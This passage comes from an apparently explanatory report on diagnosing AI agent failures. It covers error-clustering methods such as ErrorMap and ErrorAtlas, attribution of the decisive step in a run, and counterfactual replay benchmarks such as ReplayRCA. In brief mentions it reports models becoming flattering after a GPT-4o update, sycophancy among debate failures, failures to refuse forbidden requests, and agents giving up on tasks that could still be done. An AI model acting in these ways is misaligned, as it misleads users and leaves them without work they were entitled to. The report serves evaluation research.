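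Algorithms can search for such groups automatically. They typically convert each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers, and then look for clusters with an unusually high error rate. Domino, one of the best-known algorithms, correctly identified 36% of 1,235 problem groups in a 2022 test, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

A group is useful only if someone can work out what its members have in common. In 2023, Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups found by two such algorithms and asked them where an object-detection model was going wrong. The groups helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but participants struggled to form a correct hypothesis from a set of images.

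Language models usually explain their answers, so developers can group failures by the type of error instead of the type of question. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) argue in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* that the type of question is a poor guide to the type of error. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It correctly found 10, 10 and 1, and listed all three orders in its working, but included only one in its final answer. A developer who grouped failures by question would have counted this as a failure in mathematics, although the mathematics was right.

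### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

ErrorMap is a method for grouping failures with a language model. It has three main steps:

1. **Name the error.** An LLM judge receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short label.
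2. **Build the categories.** A model reads the labels in batches of up to 500, along with how often each occurs. It proposes categories, revises them after each batch, and finally checks them for overlap. It may create at most 25.
3. **Assign the failures.** The model puts each failure into one category. It can then repeat the second and third steps within a category to create subcategories.

As in manual error analysis, the judge looks only for the first major error. Its prompt describes the answer as incorrect, which could make the judge more likely to find fault, but the prompt also allows it to report no error.

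Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ErrorMap to build ErrorAtlas, a fixed set of 17 error categories. They collected results from 83 models on 35 datasets and sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, or roughly 7,000 in all. The most common category was a missing required element (15.6%), as in the cubes example, followed by misinterpreting the task (11.5%) and logical reasoning errors (9.1%). Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

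The researchers checked ErrorAtlas in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of failures that fitted one of the categories | 95.2% |
| How often a second model preferred the assigned category to another chosen at random | 92% |
| How often the second model accepted the judge's explanation of a failure | 89% |
| Share of the categories that reappeared with a reworded prompt and a 15% sample | 88% |
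| Share that reappeared with a smaller model and a 5% sample | 52% |

These results are less reassuring than they look because a second model, not a person, judged whether the explanations and categories were right. The judge's task was also easy. It chose between two categories, so guessing would be right half the time, and the randomly chosen alternative, such as a unit conversion error, would often be plainly wrong. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether the judge can distinguish similar categories, such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning".

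Comparing ErrorMap with human classification is more informative. MMLU-Pro, a paper introducing a difficult multiple-choice exam, had already classified GPT-4o's errors by hand, and ErrorMap produced a similar breakdown. But two methods can produce similar totals while disagreeing about many individual cases.

### The case for clustering

The best argument for clustering is that it can find failures nobody thought to list. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little earlier research on missing elements, although this was the largest category in ErrorAtlas. A list of familiar problems, such as hallucination and faulty logic, would probably not have included it.

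*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machine-built categories match the errors people notice. The study used debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A model summarised 3,211 failed debates and tagged what had gone wrong in each. The researchers started with six broad headings and found new categories by clustering the tags that did not fit existing ones. Annotators who had not seen the categories then described the errors in 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the detailed categories.

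Clustering is also cheap and fast. Pitre and colleagues' estimates for summarising, tagging and grouping the failures add up to between $13 and $24, less than a cent per failed debate. ErrorAtlas took about 7,200 model calls and three hours, whereas a single root cause analysis can take weeks. Clustering can also reveal patterns that a team investigating one incident at a time would miss.

A developer can repeat the process for each new model. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 1.5, the larger, Pro, scored 4.8% higher on average than Flash. The error categories showed that Pro made far fewer computation errors and left its reasoning incomplete less often. A team that needs a model for calculations could use this to decide whether Pro is worth the extra cost.

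### Different judges, different labels

The same failure can receive a different label if the developer changes the judge or the prompt. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt for ErrorMap's first step and compared 100 pairs of old and new labels by hand. In 75 pairs the labels differed only in detail or completeness, but in the other 25 they named different errors. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, gave three judges the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure. The judges still sometimes disagreed about the specific type of failure.

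Pitre and colleagues also tested whether models could read whole debates and assign the labels directly. The models sometimes recognised broad categories, but their results were too uneven to rely on, especially for detailed labels. Many of these labels required following evidence from turn to turn and deciding whether a later reply had really corrected an earlier mistake.

The researchers' own pipeline did much better, even though it mainly used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. It extracted evidence from each debate and then matched that evidence to the categories in separate steps. Measured against the labels human annotators had settled on, its F1 score was 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. F1 penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, and a perfect score is 1. Developers may therefore gain more from splitting the labelling into smaller steps than from using a larger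 model as the judge.

Even careful labelling varies between runs. For a related experiment, Pitre and colleagues had a model label 304 debates twice for premature consensus, in which agents agree before checking the answer. The definitions were nearly identical, but the two sets of labels agreed on 81% of the debates, with a kappa of 0.62.

### A root cause in one sentence

Some researchers claim to find the causes of errors by clustering them. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 medical cases from online communities where verified doctors had given advice. They then asked GPT-4.1 to explain the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of six models, and told it to act as a senior medical auditor conducting a "Root Cause Analysis". They gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked for one sentence on why the error had happened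 and a keyword of two to five words. They grouped the results into seven types.

This procedure shares little with a hospital's root cause analysis apart from the name. It includes no timeline or interviews, and it requires a single cause. GPT-4.1 also could not determine from an answer whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use one it had.

The most common type of error, at 35% to 48% depending on the model, was neglecting the patient's particular circumstances. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by how they apply medical knowledge, rather than by how much they have. But when they gave the six models access to medical references for a set of new cases, every model's score rose. Qwen3 14B improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, and GPT-5.2 only from 36.8% to 37.2%. In their introduction, Yan and colleagues say this confirms that the failures come from gaps in knowledge,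 which is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion. The two analyses used different sets of cases, and the references helped some models much more than others, so both explanations may be partly right.

The prompt may have influenced the result. Its sample explanation describes a model that recognised a disease but overlooked the patient's pregnancy, an error of the type GPT-4.1 then found most often. Two physicians checked the quality of the cases and the grading, but the paper reports no such check of the causes. The published counts are also unclear, since they add up to 100 for four of the models but to 123 and 133 for the other two, perhaps because some answers received more than one label.

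### What the counts measure

The size of a category depends partly on which tasks the developer tested. Computation errors made up 8.5% of all failures in ErrorAtlas but 22% of those in three difficult exams on mathematics, science and general knowledge, while the share for missing elements was 15.6% overall and 8% in the exams. Fourteen of ErrorAtlas's 35 datasets come from a single benchmark that tests whether models call software tools correctly, and a different selection would have produced a different ranking. Pitre and colleagues found calculation errors in 26% of failed debates about finance, compared with 3% of other failed debates.

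A developer who clusters failures from live use avoids this problem, because the tasks come from customers. But the counts can still change when customers' requests change. If the shop starts selling furniture, delivery problems may come to outnumber refund errors even though the agent is no worse at handling either.

An error type's share of all failures can also rise while the number of those errors falls. Suppose that 75 out of 100 debates fail, 60 of them with premature consensus. After a repair, only 36 fail, 32 of them with premature consensus. The share of failures with premature consensus has risen from 80% to 89%, so a developer who tracked only the share would think the problem had got worse. Pitre and colleagues similarly found that consensus errors made up a larger share of the failures when agents could use tools, although access to evidence reduced the number of these errors.

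#### The largest category and the best remedy

Pitre and colleagues' experiments also show that the most common error labels may not indicate the most effective fix. In 95% of the failed debates, the agents failed to recover from an error or disagreement, and 83% involved a faulty consensus. These figures suggest changing how the agents debate, but increasing the team from three agents to seven, giving the agents explicit roles, or adding a supervisor did not significantly reduce the failure rate.

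Giving them evidence worked much better. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. It also made premature consensus less common, even though the debate rules stayed the same.

The labels barely reflected this. Across six datasets, errors in using tools or evidence were about equally common in failed and successful debates, at 38% and 39%. This is probably because the labels mostly describe what agents did wrong, and an agent cannot misuse a document it never received. The missing documents were a latent condition, and the transcripts mainly recorded the active failures that followed.

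Another weakness of the comparison between failed and successful debates is that the model labelled them with different prompts. The prompt for failures was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successes left out the outcome. Agents held on to a wrong interpretation in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, but some of that gap may come from the prompts, and Pitre and colleagues advise interpreting only large differences. Even without being told the outcome, the model found at least one error in 91% of the successful debates.

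### Rare but severe failures

Clustering favours common failures, but the worst ones may be rare. ErrorAtlas left out categories that were rare or uninformative. It also put failures to refuse forbidden requests in a category called "inappropriate refusal", although it defined that category as covering only excessive refusal. The category accounted for only 1.4% of failures. Someone who read only the top-level categories would not learn that this one included the opposite problem, which is probably more dangerous.

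Reading more failures reveals more kinds of error, but the gains shrink as the sample grows. Pitre and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their failed debates to see how many of the categories each sample contained. Samples of 50 contained every broad category but on average only 81% of the 26 detailed ones. Samples of 500 contained 95%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. Sycophancy was among the rarest categories and so among the last to appear.

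A random sample of 100 failures has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of missing a type of failure that makes up one in 1,000 of the total. Even if the sample includes it, a ranking by frequency will put it near the bottom. Suppose the shop's agent had once sent a customer's home address to a stranger. That single failure would rank below 14 underpayments of a few dollars each, but most people would want the shop to deal with it first.

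A developer can avoid this problem by choosing which failures to review by severity, as hospitals do. The judge can rate the worst plausible harm from each failure, and a person can then read all the serious ones, including those in small clusters. This is more useful if the judge rates every failure rather than a sample.

### Categories that go out of date

A published set of clusters becomes a fixed taxonomy once others apply it, and it can then miss new kinds of failure. MAST is based on teams whose agents work in a shared process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people or organisations and keep their information private. Some of these agents' failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as when one agent has a useful capability that the others never discover. Conversely, three of MAST's categories, including loss of conversation history,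 do not arise when each agent keeps its own record.

Rebuilding the categories for each new system solves this problem but makes comparison harder. If one year's list contains "computation error" and the next year's splits it into "wrong formula" and "arithmetic slip", a developer cannot tell whether the model has improved. Even a published list can change. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system of checks for teams of agents, leaves out how often each MAST failure occurs because the percentages differ between revisions of the MAST paper.

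A developer can reduce both problems by keeping the old list and adding a "none of these" option. If more failures start to fall under that option, the developer can cluster them and add new categories. Before comparing the new results with last year's, the developer should relabel a sample of last year's failures using the new list and the same judge.

### Clustering, fixed taxonomies and root cause analysis

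The three methods have different strengths, and a team might use all of them on the same set of failures.

| | Error clustering | Fixed taxonomy | Root cause analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New categories | Can find them, though rare ones may require thousands of failures | Misses them unless coders can mark a case as "none of these" | Can uncover unexpected causes, but only in the events it examines |
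| Comparability over time | Poor if the categories are rebuilt each time | Good while the definitions and coders stay the same | Poor, because teams investigate different events and describe causes differently |
| Cost per case | Under a cent with a small model, or a few minutes by hand | Similar, once the list exists | Often weeks of part-time work by a team |
| Severity | Ignored unless someone rates it separately | Ignored unless the list includes it | Usually decides which events a team investigates |
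| Causal support | Weak: shows what failures have in common | Weak: a label may assume a cause that nobody has tested | Moderate: documents and interviews can confirm that a weakness existed, but not always that it mattered |
| Link to a remedy | Shows where to look, but the largest group may not need the most effective repair | Suggests a standard remedy if the label is right | Produces specific recommendations, which are often weak |

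After the team has chosen a remedy, a cluster can also serve as a set of test cases. The shop could run its repaired agent on all 14 wrong refunds instead of only the one that led to a complaint. It should also include the 36 correct refunds, in case the repair breaks those.

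## Can replaying a failure show what caused it?

Grouping the 14 wrong refunds shows what they have in common, but to find out whether a shared feature caused them, somebody has to change it and see what happens. Hospitals cannot do this with a past event. After a surgeon implants the wrong lens, nobody can go back and rerun the operation without the second lens in the room. A developer who has kept an agent's trace, tools and data can often rerun a failure. In counterfactual replay, the developer restores the failed run to an earlier state, changes one thing and lets the agent continue.

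The shop could restore the refund run to the moment after the search, put the newer policy first in the list and see whether the agent still pays $64. It would have to do this many times, with and without the change, because the agent may act differently each time. Reading the trace is much quicker, so replay is worth the effort only if reading often leads to the wrong answer.

### Finding the decisive step by reading

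Most research on this problem asks a judge to name a run's decisive step, the earliest step that would have made the run succeed if corrected. In the wrong refund this is probably step 3, where the agent opened the older policy. Paying $80 at step 5 would also have worked, but step 3 came earlier. Someone could argue for step 2, because a search for the "current" policy might have listed the newer document first. The answer depends on what counts as a correction, so careful readers can disagree.

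In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a labelled set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Their best results for finding the decisive step were 25.5% on the 126 runs by automatically designed teams and 8.8% on the 58 runs by human-designed teams. Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (2026) set eleven LLM judges the same kind of task, and GPT-5.5 came first with 45.2%. Later models, including GPT-6 Astra, still missed the decisive step in about half of the runs.

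*Who&When Pro*, a much larger collection from 2026, uses deliberately inserted errors, so their location is not in dispute. Its developers exactly replayed the first part of a successful run, inserted one error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step.

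Xu and Gao tested three judges on 311 of these runs, all by the text-game agent ALFAgent. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. But a simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another agent. In one run, the agent writes that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. A judge has to compare the two steps to recognise the error. The classifier could not compare steps. It relied on clues such as the words "already", "so" and "now", which were more common in the injected errors.

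Natural failures seem to contain fewer such clues. On AFTraj, which includes both injected and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two groups also contained different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, developers who want a judge for natural failures should test it on them.

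### Always naming the last step

The position of a step can also reveal the answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step without reading any of the run. On three sets of customer-service runs, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tested on those sets.

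The three sets behind this range all come from a collection that Naagarajan and Streif built using airline and retail tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, but other researchers have cited the range as if it described existing benchmarks in general. The rule scores only 12% on the Who&When runs by human-designed teams, and 15% on a fourth set of Naagarajan and Streif's airline runs, in which the agent used a different model.

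The high scores result from how the labels work. Most of the agents in the three sets failed by giving up, typically by passing the customer to a human while the task was still possible. No single step had ruined these runs, so by convention the label marked the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run. Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for steps that had ruined a run. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) contained a step that made this impossible. On failures with such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

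The same convention made some judges look worse than they were. Mistral-Small-24B could read the runs but looked for an earlier mistake than the labelled one, and it agreed with the label in 41% of failures in one airline set. Its agreement rose to 85% when the researchers told it to count the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a judge beats the best rule based only on position. Several published systems still beat that rule on Who&When, and the best is right about three times as often. But this comparison only measures how often a judge agrees with the label, and nobody has checked whether correcting the step it named would have made the run succeed.

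### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by carrying it out. The benchmark simulates the back office of an online retailer, where an agent handles tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A program checks the final result, including every refund to the cent.

A failure enters the benchmark only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the same task. The researchers also restarted each failed run five times at its first irreversible action, without correcting anything, and discarded it if the agent then succeeded more than once. For each remaining failure, the test goes as follows:

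1. A diagnosing model reads the whole trace, which has 66 steps on average. It knows that the run failed but not why.
2. It names one step and one action to replace the agent's own.
3. Software rebuilds the state before that step by repeating the earlier actions, and checks that every result matches the original exactly.
4. The software carries out the replacement action, and the agent continues alone. This happens five times.
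5. The software restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action, again with five continuations. Canale and Soulis call this the placebo.

The diagnosing model cannot write advice to the agent, because the software deletes free-text reasons and shortens other text. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

Suppose the shop tests the wrong refund in this way, and a model proposes that the agent should have opened the newer policy at step 3. With that replacement, the agent pays $80 in four of five continuations. With the original action it pays $80 in one of five, because it goes on to open the newer policy as well. The score is:

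4/5 − 1/5 = 80% − 20% = +60 percentage points

Without the placebo, the shop would have credited the diagnosis with successes the agent would have achieved anyway. But ten continuations are too few to settle a single case. If the replacement made no difference and five of the ten continuations happened to succeed, at least four of those successes would still fall in the corrected group about 10% of the time by chance. The benchmark reduces this noise by averaging over many failures. A shop that cares about one failure could run 50 continuations of each kind.

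#### What the models could repair

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, +32.3. Each score had a margin of error of about ±10 points, and none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Settings also affected the order. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort because of a limit on output length. With the highest effort and a larger limit, Haiku scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth. The results therefore don't rank the models reliably, but they show that one well-chosen action can rescue many of these runs.

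The placebo made a large difference to the scores. When the researchers repeated the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations without any help.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, but only +28.1 when the researchers made it always choose the last one. Choosing the same step as other models did not guarantee a high score either. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, but it ranked eighth.

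In one case, scores ranged from −60 to +80 depending on the diagnosis. An agent had issued a series of refunds for late deliveries but failed the check because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43 and scored +60 or +80. Three others had the agent look up an order at step 34 and scored between +20 and +60. Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund at step 42 and scored −60, because the agent then failed in all five continuations, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original action. Someone who read this diagnosis without the replay results might have found it convincing.

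#### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per run, and it did not know whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures to measure how often supervisors interfered unnecessarily.

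Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards:

| Model | Score when explaining afterwards | Score when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures but the weakest of the five supervisors, and its drop between the two tasks was the only statistically significant difference. The fifth supervisor, the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored +43.5. Hindsight could have helped Sol explain failures, since it then had information about the failure and how the run ended. But the other three models had the same information and did about as well without it.

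Sol's choice of interventions may explain more. Sol made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, in 81% of its interventions, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to act earlier in the run. The agent then had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. Whatever the reason, a developer who chose among these five supervisors by the quality of their explanations could have picked the worst one.

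### The argument for running the experiment

Canale and Soulis use replay to score repairs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should have evidence from replay. They would also accept a method that takes fewer resources, if someone has validated it against replay experiments. They argue this because labels on a finished trace, such as MAST's, can't be used to tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Hiding the outcome from whoever reads the trace does not fix this. When they tried to learn from labels how attacks reach agents, they could not separate the agents' behaviour from the benchmark's design.

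They propose that the experimenter restore the state of a run, change only the history that the agent sees, and compare what happens with and without the change. They describe four kinds of change, which the shop could apply to the refund:

| Change to the history | In the refund run | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Show the text of the new policy where the agent had read the old one | Whether the old text led to the wrong payment |
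| Attribute the same text to another source | Present the old policy as something the customer quoted | Whether the agent trusted the text because it came from the shop |
| Substitute neutral text of equal length | Replace the earlier messages with irrelevant ones | Whether the content mattered, or only the amount of text |
| Insert an error | Add the old policy to a run in which the agent had read only the new one | Whether the old text is enough to cause a failure |

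Such changes can have large effects. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Nobody could have learned this by labelling the original traces, because the words were the same.

If the error has also changed the world, changing the history does not undo that. By step 6 the shop has paid the customer $64, and showing the agent the new policy then would not alter the payment. To measure the full effect of the old policy, the shop would have to restart the run before step 5.

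#### Snapshots that look identical

A replay also has to restore the original state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed procedure instead of a model to choose the actions, so any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each state five times from snapshots with identical contents. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

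The program used a sequence of random numbers to decide when a tool would fail, but the snapshots did not record how far it had advanced through that sequence. All five copies therefore started the sequence from the beginning instead of from the point the original run had reached. Once the researchers saved that position as well, the restored runs matched the original in all 24 states.

The final grades were the same throughout, so a developer who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. No model took part, so the experiment does not show whether such differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

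Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar problems in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs. Using the declared settings, they reproduced the printed output, database changes and verdict of 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, the number rose to 68. Most of the additional 26 had differed only in printed text. When they compared only the database changes and verdicts, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the added resets.

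One run passed every check under both methods. The researchers then added the same request for a password-reset code to both versions, and it changed their databases differently because the random number generators were in different states. A replay can therefore pass a reasonable set of checks even when the developer has not restored everything.

These restoration faults matter less when a developer compares two groups of continuations from the same restored state, as ReplayRCA does with its placebo, because they affect both groups. But the restored run may differ from the original in ways nobody has noticed, so the faults matter more when a developer claims to explain why the original run failed.

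### Two other ways to test a step

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. They count a step as responsible if any of its three corrections leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks. In the two benchmarks that involved searching the web, however, they had a model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of running it. Those results fall short of the evidence that Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for.

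CausalFlow also has no placebo. If an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding whenever it continues from a certain step, three attempts will include at least one success 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so a harmless step could look like the cause of the failure.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent make one decision again with the same information and then continue, so nobody needs to propose a correction. After many repetitions, the change in the failure rate shows how much the outcome depended on that decision. But remaking an early decision also means remaking all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still reliably changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

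These methods can point to different steps in the same run. In the wrong refund run, the decisive step is probably step 3, where the agent opened the older policy. The point of commitment is probably step 4, because the agent could still have opened the second document before it worked out the amount. ReplayRCA would accept a repair at either step, or at step 5, where the agent could pay $80. A developer who reads that a tool has found "the cause" needs to know which of these definitions the tool uses.

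### Repairs and causes

A drug can lower a fever without showing what caused the fever. Similarly, paying $80 at step 5 would make the refund run succeed without revealing anything about the old policy. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limit and say their score measures effective intervention, which may not coincide with the earliest cause. Some repairs do not require a diagnosis. On a programming benchmark, Bonagiri and colleagues found that having a model revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow.

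Replay can also give confusing results when several factors interact. In the shop's records, the agent underpaid 14 of the 20 customers for whom the search had listed the old policy first. It underpaid nobody when the search listed the new policy first or when the agent opened both documents. Suppose replays confirm this pattern. Reversing the order of the titles would reduce the failure rate from 70% to zero, and so would making the agent open both documents. If the shop attributed 70 percentage points to each factor, the total would be 140, twice the actual failure rate.

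Shah's software handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every possible order of removal. In the refund case, whichever factor the shop removes first accounts for the full 70 points, and removing the other adds nothing, so each factor averages 35 points. This divides the responsibility sensibly, but the shop still needs to repair only one of the two.

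The opposite problem arises when a run contains several independent mistakes. Correcting one leaves the others in place, so a replay that changes a single action would show no effect, whichever action it changed. All 13 models failed on five of ReplayRCA's 62 failures, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures are of this kind.

### Runs that a developer cannot restore

All of these experiments used simulations or test problems, where a restart harms nobody. Shah explicitly excludes tools with real side effects. A developer cannot unsend an email, and replaying the refund with the shop's real payment tool would pay the customer again. The shop could replay the run with a copy of its records and a dummy payment tool, but if the customer had replied during the original run, it would also have to simulate her replies. The more a run depends on people or other companies' systems, the less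 certain the shop can be that the replay resembles the original.

The model may also be hard to restore. If a company rents its model, the provider may have changed or withdrawn it, and even the same version can answer differently under identical settings.

Some failures also disappear on replay. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent that completed 92% of the tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three tasks that it failed consistently. When they restarted those runs without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. A replay can still show where such a run went wrong, but a correction has little room to improve on the placebo. If agents become more reliable, more of their remaining failures may disappear on replay.

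### Training and organisational causes

In ReplayRCA, the diagnosing model can change only an action, so the benchmark mainly finds active failures. To test a latent condition, a developer has to change the agent's surroundings. Shah's software lets a developer do this by replacing a tool's result, editing the history or substituting another model partway through a run. The shop could use it to test the two remaining hypotheses from its root cause analysis, one about the order of the titles and one about the agent's instructions.

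Causes in training are harder to identify. Developers could run the same conversations through GPT-4o from before and after the April 2025 update to confirm that the update made it more flattering. But to find out which of the update's several changes mattered, OpenAI would have had to train more versions of the model, leaving out a different change each time, which takes far more computation than replaying a conversation.

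Replaying a run can't reveal organisational causes, because they lie outside the run. If the shop removed the old policy from a copy of its document store and the agent then always paid $80, that would confirm that the old document mattered, but not explain why it was still there. The shop learned why only by interviewing the employee who had published the new policy.
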